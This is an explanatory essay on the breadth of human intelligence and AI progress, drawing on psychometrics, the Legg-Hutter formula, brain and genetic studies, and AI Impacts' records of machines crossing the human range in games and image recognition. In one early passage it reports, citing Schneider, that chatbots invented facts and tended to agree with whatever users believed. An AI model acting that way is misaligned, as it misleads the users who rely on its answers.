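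Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to be very uneven by human standards, probably superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within one subject. They call AI "strange intelligence" and human thinking "familiar intelligence."

Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture in ways no person would notice and make a program mislabel it, for instance by calling a strawberry a toy poodle. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, so these mistakes don't prove, as critics have claimed, that the programs understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Mislabeling a picture shows that a program has a blind spot, but it is little evidence about the program's other abilities.

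Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes AI chatbots as "savant systems," with extreme abilities alongside significant deficits. The chatbots she discusses could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they invented facts and tended to agree with whatever their users already believed.

Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behavior on mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. To turn a chatbot into one, its makers would have to fix its faults and make it worse at everything it does better than we do, which they have no reason to do. A machine could therefore outperform us in every way without ever having been at our level. Anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as a warning that superintelligence is near might wait too long.

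Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains. This doesn't follow. A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but a machine with uneven strengths, like System C, could still be better than the best human even at what it does worst.

### Do abilities go together?

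Psychologists can reply with the general factor, *g*, which makes a single ranking of people more informative than the example of A and B suggests. But such a ranking still has many exceptions. If two abilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the person who is better at one is also better at the other in only two out of three pairs of people.

*g* also describes differences within one species. People share a brain design, so anything that affects the whole brain, such as an illness in infancy or years of schooling, can raise or lower many abilities at once. Machines don't have to follow this pattern. A child who is unusually good at arithmetic probably has a good vocabulary too, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any child and has no vocabulary.

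Researchers have looked for similar factors among language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that the factors changed within a few months as new models appeared. Unlike human populations, the population of AI models changes too quickly for this kind of analysis.

Still, the abilities of language models are clearly related. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on the same 16,108 questions. The oldest did badly on nearly everything and the newest generally did best, but the order of those in between depended on the ability being tested. A rough ranking therefore works only when the gap between two models is large enough.

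### A formula for universal intelligence

Another reply is to choose the weights by a general principle. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent, meaning anything that receives information and acts to achieve goals, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is. The sum includes every environment that a computer could produce, as long as the total reward is finite. The formula gives any person, animal or machine a single number.

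In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Each extra bit in the program an environment needs halves its weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the criticism that this gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. A physics laboratory would need an extremely long program, so most of what separates Einstein from a student would barely affect their scores.

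The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In one possible language, the single bit 0 produces a game of chess against a particular opponent, and every other program has to begin with twenty 1s. Chess then has a weight of one-half and all the other environments together have a weight of at most about one-millionth, so a chess program would score higher than Einstein. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the general point that, with the right choice of language, performance in any one environment can determine the score almost completely. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for example to the language of the simplest possible computer, but choosing a restriction is another decision about what should count.

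The formula therefore still depends on a choice of weights. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats it as one member of a family of measures, one for each way of weighting environments. If one agent does better than another in even a single environment, someone can choose a language in which it ranks higher. A ranking holds in every language only if the higher-ranked agent does at least as well in every environment, as System C does.

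The measure also has a practical problem, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### Measuring 18 demands separately

Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 separate scales rather than using a single total. Their method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The scales include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, five kinds of knowledge, how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

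GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated all 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Unlike an IQ, this score doesn't depend on how anyone else performed.

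The task determines which abilities matter, so nobody has to weight them. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and exceeding the other three requirements won't help. Microsoft's account of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. This is better than chance, but GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the original questions correctly, so always predicting success on those would have been 71 percent accurate.

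The profiles are uneven in the way Schneider and others would expect. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step, including some small ones, were better at logic and at understanding other minds. But the questions were all text, and very few were hard enough to test the best models. Scores above 5 are estimates from easier questions, so they are poor evidence of how far a machine exceeds human ability.

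Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make each of these levels correspond to the share of the world's population that could answer a question at that level. The original rule of thumb was that each extra level divides this share by ten, but they estimate a factor of about 5 for knowledge and 32 for the length of a task. At those rates, about one person in 3,500 could answer a level 5 question about knowledge, but only one in 34 million could complete a task at level 5 for length. A model that scores 5 on both scales would therefore match a much rarer human ability in task length than in knowledge.

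Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate from smaller groups' results how the world's population would score. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from part of it. The predictions were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on international school tests. On the scale for comprehension and expression, people found questions with higher ratings hardly more difficult, which suggests that the ratings measure something other than difficulty. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so matching its average is easier than matching a healthy, educated adult.

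A separate online analysis used real results from 13- and 14-year-olds instead of these estimates. It found that language models overtook good students of that age in 2023 and 2024 on every group of abilities it could compare. But school tests are almost no help in placing top performers such as Einstein on these scales. Researchers would need questions that only a few living people can answer, and enough of those people willing to take the test.

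### Comparing minds one task at a time

Without agreed weights, there is no single line from a mouse to Einstein and beyond. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about distances on that line, and changing the weights can change the distances without changing the order, as with C's lead over B. Nobody can therefore settle whether the human range is narrow or wide for intelligence as a whole.

Minds can still be compared on particular tasks. Chess players differ measurably in skill, and so do people who multiply numbers in their heads. A company with a professor-level machine can test whether it proves theorems better than the best mathematicians and plans experiments better than the best experimenters. If it is better at proofs but not at experiments, averaging the two results would hide that difference, which the company needs to know. The company can also weight the tasks to suit its own business,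 and those weights can be useful without being neutral.

A machine would exceed the limits of human cognition if it produced a single result that the best humans could neither produce nor understand, even if it was worse than a first-year student at everything else. Whether it exceeds them therefore doesn't depend on how much weight each ability gets in an overall ranking.

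## What brains and genes show about exceptional ability

If the most brilliant people are built differently from everyone else, the difference should appear in their brains or DNA. Most researchers who have looked for it measured ability with IQ tests, so their results are better evidence about test scores than about genius. But their data come from hundreds of thousands of people, rather than from stories about von Neumann alone.

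### Brain size

In 1855 Rudolph Wagner, an anatomist at Göttingen, preserved the brain of his colleague Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of the time. Gauss's brain had an intricate pattern of grooves, but so did a washerwoman's. According to Scientific American's *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain*, Wagner later published measurements of 964 brains and found that neither weight nor folds corresponded to intellect.

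Modern brain scans show a weak link between brain size and intelligence that Wagner missed. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and 1 would mean that brain volume predicted IQ exactly. Different analyses of the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, but most reasonable ones gave about 0.25. The first scanner study of healthy men had reported 0.51, and estimates have tended to shrink since.

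Combining many small studies also mixes different tests and scanners. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by using data from one large British health study. The sample was 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a brain scan and had taken at least one of four mental tests. The correlation between brain volume and general intelligence was 0.276 after adjusting for age and sex.

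Among people of the same age and sex, one standard deviation in brain size is roughly 100 cubic centimeters. With a correlation of 0.276 between brain size and IQ, a person whose brain is larger by that amount would score about four IQ points higher on average. In a random pair, the person with the bigger brain would have the higher IQ about 59% of the time. People with an IQ of 145 would have brains about 0.8 standard deviations larger than average, on average, but about a fifth of the population would have brains at least that large.

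Brain size therefore can't explain von Neumann's ability. A brain would have to be around three times the normal size for volume alone to raise a person's expected score by six standard deviations. Men's brains are also larger than women's by an average of 1.41 standard deviations, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of the field, suggests that other features of the brain make up for the difference in size.

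### Neurons and connections

Some of those other features might distinguish exceptional people more clearly, but they are hard to measure. Scientists don't even know exactly how many neurons a typical human brain has. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the number somewhere between 61 and 99 billion.

Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) examined living neurons from healthy brain tissue that surgeons had to remove from 46 people to treat epilepsy or brain tumors. The patients had taken IQ tests before surgery. Those with higher scores had neurons with longer and more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Their neurons also stayed faster during repeated firing. In 2022 the same Amsterdam laboratory reported that people with higher scores had a thicker left temporal cortex, with larger neurons packed less densely.

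Erhan Genç and colleagues (2018) used a scanning method that estimates how densely nerve fibers branch. In 259 healthy people, those with higher intelligence test scores had less dense branching, and a second sample of 498 people showed the same pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the bigger dendrites found in the surgery patients, although the scans measured branching in a volume of tissue, while the Amsterdam researchers measured individual neurons.

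Small samples tend to exaggerate findings like these. In a study of 25 people, a correlation has to be about 0.40 or more to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation is 0.25, every significant result from a study that size is too high, and these are the results journals are more likely to publish. Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) examined scans of about 50,000 people and found that most links between single brain measurements and behavior were too weak to detect reliably without thousands of people.

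Combining many brain measurements predicts intelligence better than using one. Cox and colleagues used several measures of the brain's grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies, and its white matter, which connects them. Together these accounted for 5.4 percent of the differences in general intelligence in middle age and 13.6 percent in older people, whose brains also differ in how well they have aged. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) scanned 884 young adults at rest and recorded which brain regions became active together. From those patterns they predicted about 20 percent of the differences in general intelligence.

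Twenty percent is more than brain size accounts for, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. On all the measures that predict scores, such as how thick the cortex is or how strongly two regions work together, people differ only in degree. None of these studies found a part of the brain or a connection that only the highest scorers have.

### Einstein's brain

Studies of ordinary volunteers include hardly any scientists of Einstein's rank, so some researchers have examined Einstein's brain. When he died in Princeton in April 1955, the pathologist on call, Thomas Harvey, removed it without the family's permission. It weighed 1,230 grams, less than the average man's. Harvey photographed it, had a technician cut it into 240 blocks, and took the pieces with him when the hospital fired him. A neuroscientist finally published a study of them when Harvey was 72.

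Marian Diamond and colleagues (1985) counted the cells in four areas of Einstein's brain and compared them with the same areas in 11 other men. In one area of the left parietal lobe, toward the back of the head, Einstein had more glial cells per neuron. Glial cells support and nourish neurons. Diamond had found that rodents in stimulating surroundings developed more glial cells per neuron. She therefore thought Einstein's extra glial cells came from heavy use of that part of his brain, but journalists reported them as the cause of his genius.

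The psychologist Terence Hines doubts that Diamond found anything. His review of the research on Einstein's brain, *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (2014), rejects the claim that the brain's structure reflects Einstein's abilities. By his count, quoted in Neuroskeptic's *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?* (2014), Diamond's team examined seven quantities in each of four areas, 28 comparisons in all, and reported one significant difference. At the usual 5 percent standard, 28 comparisons of an ordinary brain would produce 1.4 significant differences on average.

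Britt Anderson and Harvey (1996) reported that the cortex at the front of Einstein's brain was thinner than normal and its neurons more tightly packed. They compared it with only five other brains, and on any given measurement an ordinary brain has a one in three chance of ranking first or last out of six. The Amsterdam study also found the opposite pattern, with less tightly packed neurons in patients with higher scores, though in a different part of the cortex.

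Sandra Witelson and colleagues used a larger comparison group, of 35 men and 56 women, in *The exceptional brain of Albert Einstein* (1999). From Harvey's photographs and measurements, they found that Einstein's parietal lobes were about 15 percent wider than normal. These lobes help people reason about space and numbers, so their width seemed a more promising explanation. They also reported that he lacked the parietal operculum, a fold of tissue beside a major groove. Witelson thought early growth of the parietal lobes had pushed the groove forward.

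That second report was wrong. In *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein*, Falk, Lepore and Noe (2013) studied 14 newly recovered photographs, many taken from unusual angles, and found the operculum. They compared Einstein's folds with published descriptions of 85 other brains and listed several unusual features, including four ridges instead of the usual three on the right frontal lobe. He also had an enlarged knob in the area that controls the left hand, as some violinists do, and he had played the violin since childhood.

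The knob illustrates a general problem with these studies. Even a real peculiarity in a physicist's brain may result from decades of doing physics. Kubilay Aydin and colleagues (2007) compared 26 mathematicians with 23 other academics and found denser grey matter in the mathematicians' parietal lobes. In one region, those who had been mathematicians longer had denser grey matter, which suggests that practice produced at least some of the difference.

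Researchers also chose their explanations after seeing the brain. Falk and colleagues linked the expanded face and tongue area of Einstein's motor cortex to his remark that his thinking was partly muscular. Hines replied that nobody who read the remark beforehand would have predicted an enlarged tongue area. In Discover's *Probing Einstein's Brain for Clues to His Genius*, Falk's co-author Frederick Lepore wonders whether Einstein pictured curved spacetime with his parietal lobes but admits there is no way to prove it. Hines proposed a fairer test, in which experts would try to distinguish unlabeled slides of Einstein's brain from those of average brains.

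Even if experts could show that Einstein's brain was unusual, that would not link the difference to his genius, because everyone's brain is unusual in some way if you measure enough of it. Linking a feature to genius would require the brains of dozens of physicists comparable to Einstein, and there haven't been that many.

### Thousands of small genetic effects

Genetic studies, by contrast, can include millions of people. Any two people differ at a few million of the roughly three billion positions in their DNA. A place where people commonly differ is called a variant. In a genome-wide association study, researchers check millions of variants to see which versions go with higher test scores.

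Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) did this for 269,867 people in 14 groups and found 205 regions of DNA associated with intelligence. Together, all the variants they measured predicted only about 5 percent of the differences in scores in new samples. A later study that used their data, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, linked genes for a larger head with higher intelligence. This is some evidence that size itself helps a little.

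Many more people have told researchers how long they stayed in school than have taken an IQ test. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) therefore studied years of education in about three million people and found 3,952 genetic variants associated with it, none with a large effect on its own. Their genetic predictor accounted for 12 to 16 percent of the differences in schooling, but its association with schooling fell by about half after they allowed for the parents' genes, which can affect a child through the home as well as inheritance.

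Twin studies suggest that genes matter much more than these predictors can yet capture. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) compiles IQ correlations of 0.82 for identical twins raised together, 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, and 0.47 for ordinary siblings. But these figures describe people with broadly similar schooling and nutrition. Hsu also notes that raw scores on some tests rose by the equivalent of 30 IQ points over about a century, far too fast for genetic change to be responsible.

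### Are the highest scorers a separate group?

Relatives' IQ scores can show whether extreme scores have a different cause from ordinary variation. Siblings of people with mild intellectual disability have an average IQ of about 85, as you would expect if the whole family had somewhat unfavorable versions of many genes. Siblings of people with severe disability average close to 100. Severe disability often comes from a single new mutation that the rest of the family doesn't have, so it is a separate condition rather than the low end of the usual range.

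Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, looked for a similar break at the top. Sweden tested nearly all its 18-year-old men for military service between 1968 and 2010, about three million in total. From these records, the researchers took more than 350,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins, and picked out the men in the top 5 percent for intelligence. If high intelligence came from rare mutations, these men's brothers would have been of ordinary intelligence. Instead, the researchers found that high intelligence runs in families and has the same genetic and environmental causes as intelligence in the rest of the range.

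*Genetics and intelligence differences*, a review, describes another study with a similar result. In 11,000 pairs of twins, genes accounted for 50 percent of the chance of being in the top 15 percent for intelligence and 55 percent of the differences across the whole range. The gap between the two figures is within the margin of error.

The psychologist David Lykken proposed that genius comes from rare combinations of genes that work only together. This would explain why geniuses sometimes come from unremarkable families. Identical twins would share the whole combination, but other siblings almost never would, so identical twins should be more than twice as alike as other siblings. For intelligence in general, the correlations are 0.82 for identical twins and 0.47 for other siblings, which doesn't fit that pattern.

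The correlation between siblings' IQs, 0.47, also helps explain why exceptionally able people can have unremarkable families. At that correlation, the brothers and sisters of someone with an IQ of 170 should average about 133, which would make them clever but unlikely to be famous for it.

The Swedish study can't rule out Lykken's idea for the very best minds. The top 5 percent starts at an IQ of about 125, and if one man in a million had a special combination of genes, the three million would have included only three of them. Other researchers have recruited people with much higher scores. In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) looked for variants that change proteins. They compared 1,393 people whose IQs were above 147 with 3,253 others and found no single variant reliably associated with very high intelligence, according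 to a follow-up paper, *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*.

Delilah Zabaneh and colleagues (2018) studied variants across the whole genome in 1,238 people with an average IQ of around 170. The genetic influences on their scores correlated at 0.86 with those on intelligence in the general population. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same variants mattered in the same proportions. This is the best evidence that even people with extraordinary scores differ from others in degree rather than in kind, although the study measured high test scores at a young age, not achievements such as the theory of relativity.

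### Many small defects

Many genetic variants affect intelligence, but surprisingly, natural selection hasn't replaced all the worse ones with better ones. AI Impacts argues that selection can't remove harmful mutations as fast as new ones appear in each generation. Biologists call the harmful mutations that a population carries its mutational load.

Suppose each child is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of children by a thousandth. Mutations accumulate until the average person carries 1,000. At that point, selection removes about one per person in each generation, as many as arise, so the average stops growing. People inherit these mutations partly at random, so some carry more than others, with a standard deviation of about √1000, or 32.

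Hsu uses almost the same numbers in a simplified model. In this model, an average person carries 1,000 harmful variants, someone three standard deviations above average carries 900, and someone three below carries 1,100. A person with an IQ of 145 therefore has 200 fewer harmful variants, each with a small effect, than a person with an IQ of 55.

AI Impacts points out that the balance depends only on how often mutations arise, how much harm each does and how strongly selection acts against them. The variation we see therefore reveals little about how hard it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts adds that the variation would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

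Some evidence suggests that harmful mutations affect mental ability. Hsu found that two people with low scores tend to differ at more places in their DNA than two people with high scores, which is what we would expect if rare variants usually lower scores. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the protein-coding DNA of more than 450,000 British adults and found that those with a greater number of rare, damaging variants in important genes tended to do worse on measures of mental ability.

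Comparing the children of older and younger fathers is a more direct test, because older fathers pass on more new mutations. *The effect of paternal age on offspring intelligence and personality* (2013) found no reliable effect on children's IQ after controlling for the parents' intelligence. But a father who is twenty years older passes on only a few dozen extra mutations, and most of them do nothing, so the effect could be too small to detect in one generation.

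Mutational load can't be the whole explanation, since many of the variants researchers have found are common, and a version that half the population carries is hardly a defect. To the extent that mutational load does explain the differences between people, it counts against the idea that geniuses have differently designed brains, because von Neumann would have had the same brain design as everyone else, with fewer faults.

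### The chimpanzee comparison

Mutational load explains why people differ, but Scott Alexander thinks it leaves the main puzzle unsolved. It still seemed to him that the gap between a mouse and an average person must be far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He is right that the argument doesn't address this. The balance between mutation and selection determines how many defects separate two people, but we can't infer from it how large a standard deviation of human intelligence is compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

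From a rough comparison of brain sizes, Alexander suggests that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot might equal the difference between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports brain volumes from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men, a difference of 450. A chimpanzee's brain is between 275 and 500 cubic centimeters, so the smallest human brain in the sample was 550 to 775 larger. Alexander calls these gaps about the same, although by his figures the human one is only 58 to 82 percent as large.

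The comparison fails because brain volume relates to intelligence differently within our species than between species. Given the correlation Cox and colleagues found, the man with the largest of the 46 brains should score only about 20 IQ points higher than the man with the smallest. Nobody thinks a chimpanzee is only 25 or 35 IQ points behind a human with a small brain. Einstein's brain also weighed less than average, so Alexander's measure would put him closer to the chimpanzee than most of his colleagues were.

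Alexander admitted that brain size is a very weak guide. He argued that it underestimates human variation, because most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. The weak correlation between brain size and scores supports this argument, but it doesn't show how far apart people are, so we can't use brain size to tell whether his drawing or Yudkowsky's is more accurate.

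### A hundred standard deviations

Genes may say more about the space above the human range than about the range itself. Hsu asks how intelligent a person would be with the best existing version of every variant. Suppose *N* variants affect intelligence equally, their effects simply add up, and half the copies of each in the population are the better version. Everyone has two copies of each variant, or 2*N* in all. The average person has *N* better copies, with a standard deviation of √(2*N* × ½ × ½), which is √(*N*/2). Someone with only better copies has 2*N* of them, *N* more than average. In standard deviations, that person's lead is

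*N* / √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

Hsu estimates that about 10,000 variants are involved. The average person would then have 10,000 of the 20,000 possible better copies. One standard deviation is about 71 copies, so the best possible person would be 141 standard deviations above average. Hsu gives a rounder figure of about 100 standard deviations because he leaves out how common each version is. Von Neumann, at six standard deviations above average, would have had about 10,424 better copies, or 52 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent for the average person. Nobody would get all 20,000 by luck, since the odds against it are a number with about 6,000 digits.

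The estimate of 10,000 variants is very uncertain, because Hsu derived it from a signal of about 40 DNA differences, with random noise of 50 to 100. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because even 1,000 variants would give √2000, or about 45 standard deviations.

The assumption that half the copies are the better version matters more. In Hsu's model of harmful variants, most people already have the better version in most places, so there is less to gain. The average person carries 1,000 harmful variants, and a difference of about 33 variants equals one standard deviation, so someone with none would be about 30 standard deviations above average rather than 141.

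The effects are also unlikely to keep adding up. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), a twin study, attributes 66 percent of the differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to genetic effects that add up. For mental abilities more generally, it finds a more complicated mix that includes interactions between genes. Counting only the 66 percent would reduce the 141 standard deviations to about 115.

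A larger problem is that the evidence for simply adding up genetic effects comes from ordinary people. Hsu explains that if the gene versions that lower scores are rare, two that interact will seldom occur in the same person, so differences between people will look additive even when the underlying biology is not. This supports using addition to predict ordinary people's scores, but gives little reason to trust it for a person unlike anyone who has ever lived. Addition is somewhat safer when the only change is to remove rare defects, because each gene version in the result would be one that most people already have.

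The same calculation gives an impossible result for height. Hsu thinks roughly 10,000 variants affect height too, and a standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimeters, so by this calculation the tallest possible man would be nearly 12 meters tall. His bones and heart would fail long before he reached that height. Brains are also limited by the energy they use and the heat they produce, and a gene that raises test scores may cause harm elsewhere in the body.

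Hsu replies that breeders have already moved animals and plants far beyond their natural range. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the highest and lowest strains differ by 32 times the original standard deviation, and progress continues. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. But increasing oil or egg production may be easier than making a whole animal perform better. Mark Denny (2008) found that winning speeds in the three most famous American horse races had stopped improving by the 1970s, despite centuries of breeding for speed. Racehorses descend from few ancestors, though, so they may have run out of useful variants sooner than humans would.

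Hsu's more modest claim is that human genes could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person. That person would be only 12 standard deviations above average, well under half of what Hsu's model of harmful variants allows. The claim is plausible, and if true, it means von Neumann was not near the limit even for human brains. How much better such a person would think depends on how much ability a standard deviation represents. If it is 16 percent of the average, as Wechsler's measurements of simpler capacities suggest, 12 standard deviations would make someone about three times as able as the average person, and 30 would make them nearly six times as able.

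### Built the same, able to do more

The biology of human intelligence differs structurally at the bottom of the range, where a single mutation can leave someone with a severe disability while the rest of the family is unaffected. Nobody has found a mutation that has the opposite effect and turns an ordinary person's child into a von Neumann. Tooby and Cosmides's universality argument would predict this, since one random change can easily break a complicated organ but can hardly ever redesign it.

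The claim that the greatest minds are built differently therefore has little support. There is good evidence against it for people with test scores up to about 170. There is almost no evidence either way for the people Kac would have called magicians, because they are too few to study and tests would not have measured what made them exceptional.

These results don't settle whether differences in ability are "structural" in the other sense, that some people can do things others never could. Scanners can measure the thickness of a physicist's cortex, but they can't show how the physicist has organized ideas over thirty years. If some discoveries require holding a certain number of facts in mind at once, a person whose brain is slightly better but built the same way could make discoveries that others never would. The person in Hsu's calculation, 12 standard deviations above average, would have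 only genes already found in the human population, but might produce work that no living scientist could follow.

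## How long machines have taken to pass through the human range

People estimate how wide the human range is from how long machines take to pass through it, much as you can work out the distance between two towns from the length of a train journey if you know the train's speed. They take the forty years that chess programs needed to get from amateur to champion level as a sign that champions are far ahead of amateurs.

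Nobody knows how fast machines will cross the human range. The time depends on the width of the range, but also on how many people work on the problem, how fast their computers are, what methods they use and how much data they have. Even a narrow range can take decades to cross if hardly anyone is working on it.

AI Impacts partly avoids this problem by comparing different stages of progress in the same field. The history of games looks nothing like what we would expect if human minds lay as close together as they do in Yudkowsky's drawing. In that case, a program should spend most of its history below the worst human players and then quickly pass everyone else. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives an extreme version of this prediction, in which AI matches the average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein on January 2.

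### Chess, Go and checkers

AI Impacts took the forty-year figure from a graph that shows machines rising from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800. The graph apparently dates from before 1993, so its last part was a forecast, which turned out to be about right.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from a lower starting point. The Bernstein program of 1957, the first that could play a complete game, may have had a beginner's rating of about 800, a figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the end of the crossing, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. From 1957 to 2006, the crossing took about 49 years. The better-known date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

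Machines gained about 43 points a year over that period. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. The early ratings are too rough for the difference between the two rates to mean much, but progress clearly didn't slow down at the champion's level.

Go programs took more than 30 years to pass through the human range. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had earlier estimated, while the best professionals were still ahead, that programs needed about 25 years to cover most of it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts the start before 1987, by which time programs were probably better than beginners, and the end in 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are a small sample, but a new version in October beat the May version in 89 games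 out of 100. By the Elo formula, the new version was better than Ke Jie if the May version could beat him in more than 11 percent of games.

The same history can look sudden to someone who measures from a later date. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Scott Alexander once cited those six months as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but changed his mind when he saw Grace's longer record.

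AI Impacts originally estimated that checkers programs took about forty years to cross the human range, from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur to 1994. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* revises this to about 38 years, starting from a program Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It's hard to say how good Samuel's program was. In 1962 it beat a man whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, but he didn't win that title until four years later. The end date is also uncertain, because the program Chinook drew all six of its 1994 games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and became champion when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. By 2007 researchers had worked out how to play perfectly from the starting position, which guarantees at least a draw.

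### Shorter crossings

Other tasks took less time. Backgammon took about two decades, according to Grace (2015) in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating Ken Jennings in 2011, but AI Impacts guessed that going from beginner to champion would have taken at least a decade.

The fastest crossing in the collection is in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program sees a photograph and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories it belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs passed untrained people in 2012 and trained people in 2015. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 15.3 percent in 2012, and a 2015 program reached about 4.5 percent.

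The three-year figure depends on very few people. It measures how long machines took to go from untrained to trained human performance on ImageNet. The untrained group was five people, the researchers and some of their friends, with a median error rate of 19 percent. The trained standard was one person with an error rate of 5.1 percent, the better of two who had practiced on a few hundred images. Nobody classifies ImageNet images professionally, so there is no expert standard comparable to Kasparov in chess.

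AI Impacts' estimates also include the time programs needed to reach a beginner's level.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years |
| Checkers | about 4 years | about 38 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | about 0 years | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | at least 14 years | 3 years |

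Chess and StarCraft programs spent almost none of their history below the human range, while image recognition programs spent most of theirs there. The likely reason is that beginners at these tasks differ greatly in how prepared they are. A chess beginner has just learned the rules and can hardly play worse than a program that also knows only the rules. A beginner at ImageNet has been looking at things since birth, with a brain that evolved to recognize them. The human range looks wide in chess and narrow in vision partly because of this difference in preparation.

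Automated diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy started even higher in the human range. Doctors diagnose this eye disease from photographs, which most people couldn't do at all. According to Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first program, in 1996, caught 88.4 percent of cases and correctly cleared 83.5 percent of healthy eyes. Ophthalmologists in several studies averaged 82 and 95 percent on the same measures. A Google program matched eight ophthalmologists in late 2016. Johnson estimates the time needed at about ten years, though the two dates are twenty years apart. Either way, programs had only a short distance to cover, mostly in reducing false alarms, but took much longer than they did to cross the whole human range on ImageNet.

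### Effort, method and data

StarCraft illustrates how much the pace of progress depends on the effort people put in. Korzekwa (2020) counts about 21 years from the game's release in 1998, when a simple program could already beat a beginner, to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional. For most of that time, few people were working on the problem. Ben Weber, who challenged researchers in 2009 to build a professional-level program, recalls in *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?* (Weber, 2019) that a large gap between programs and professionals remained after years of competitions.

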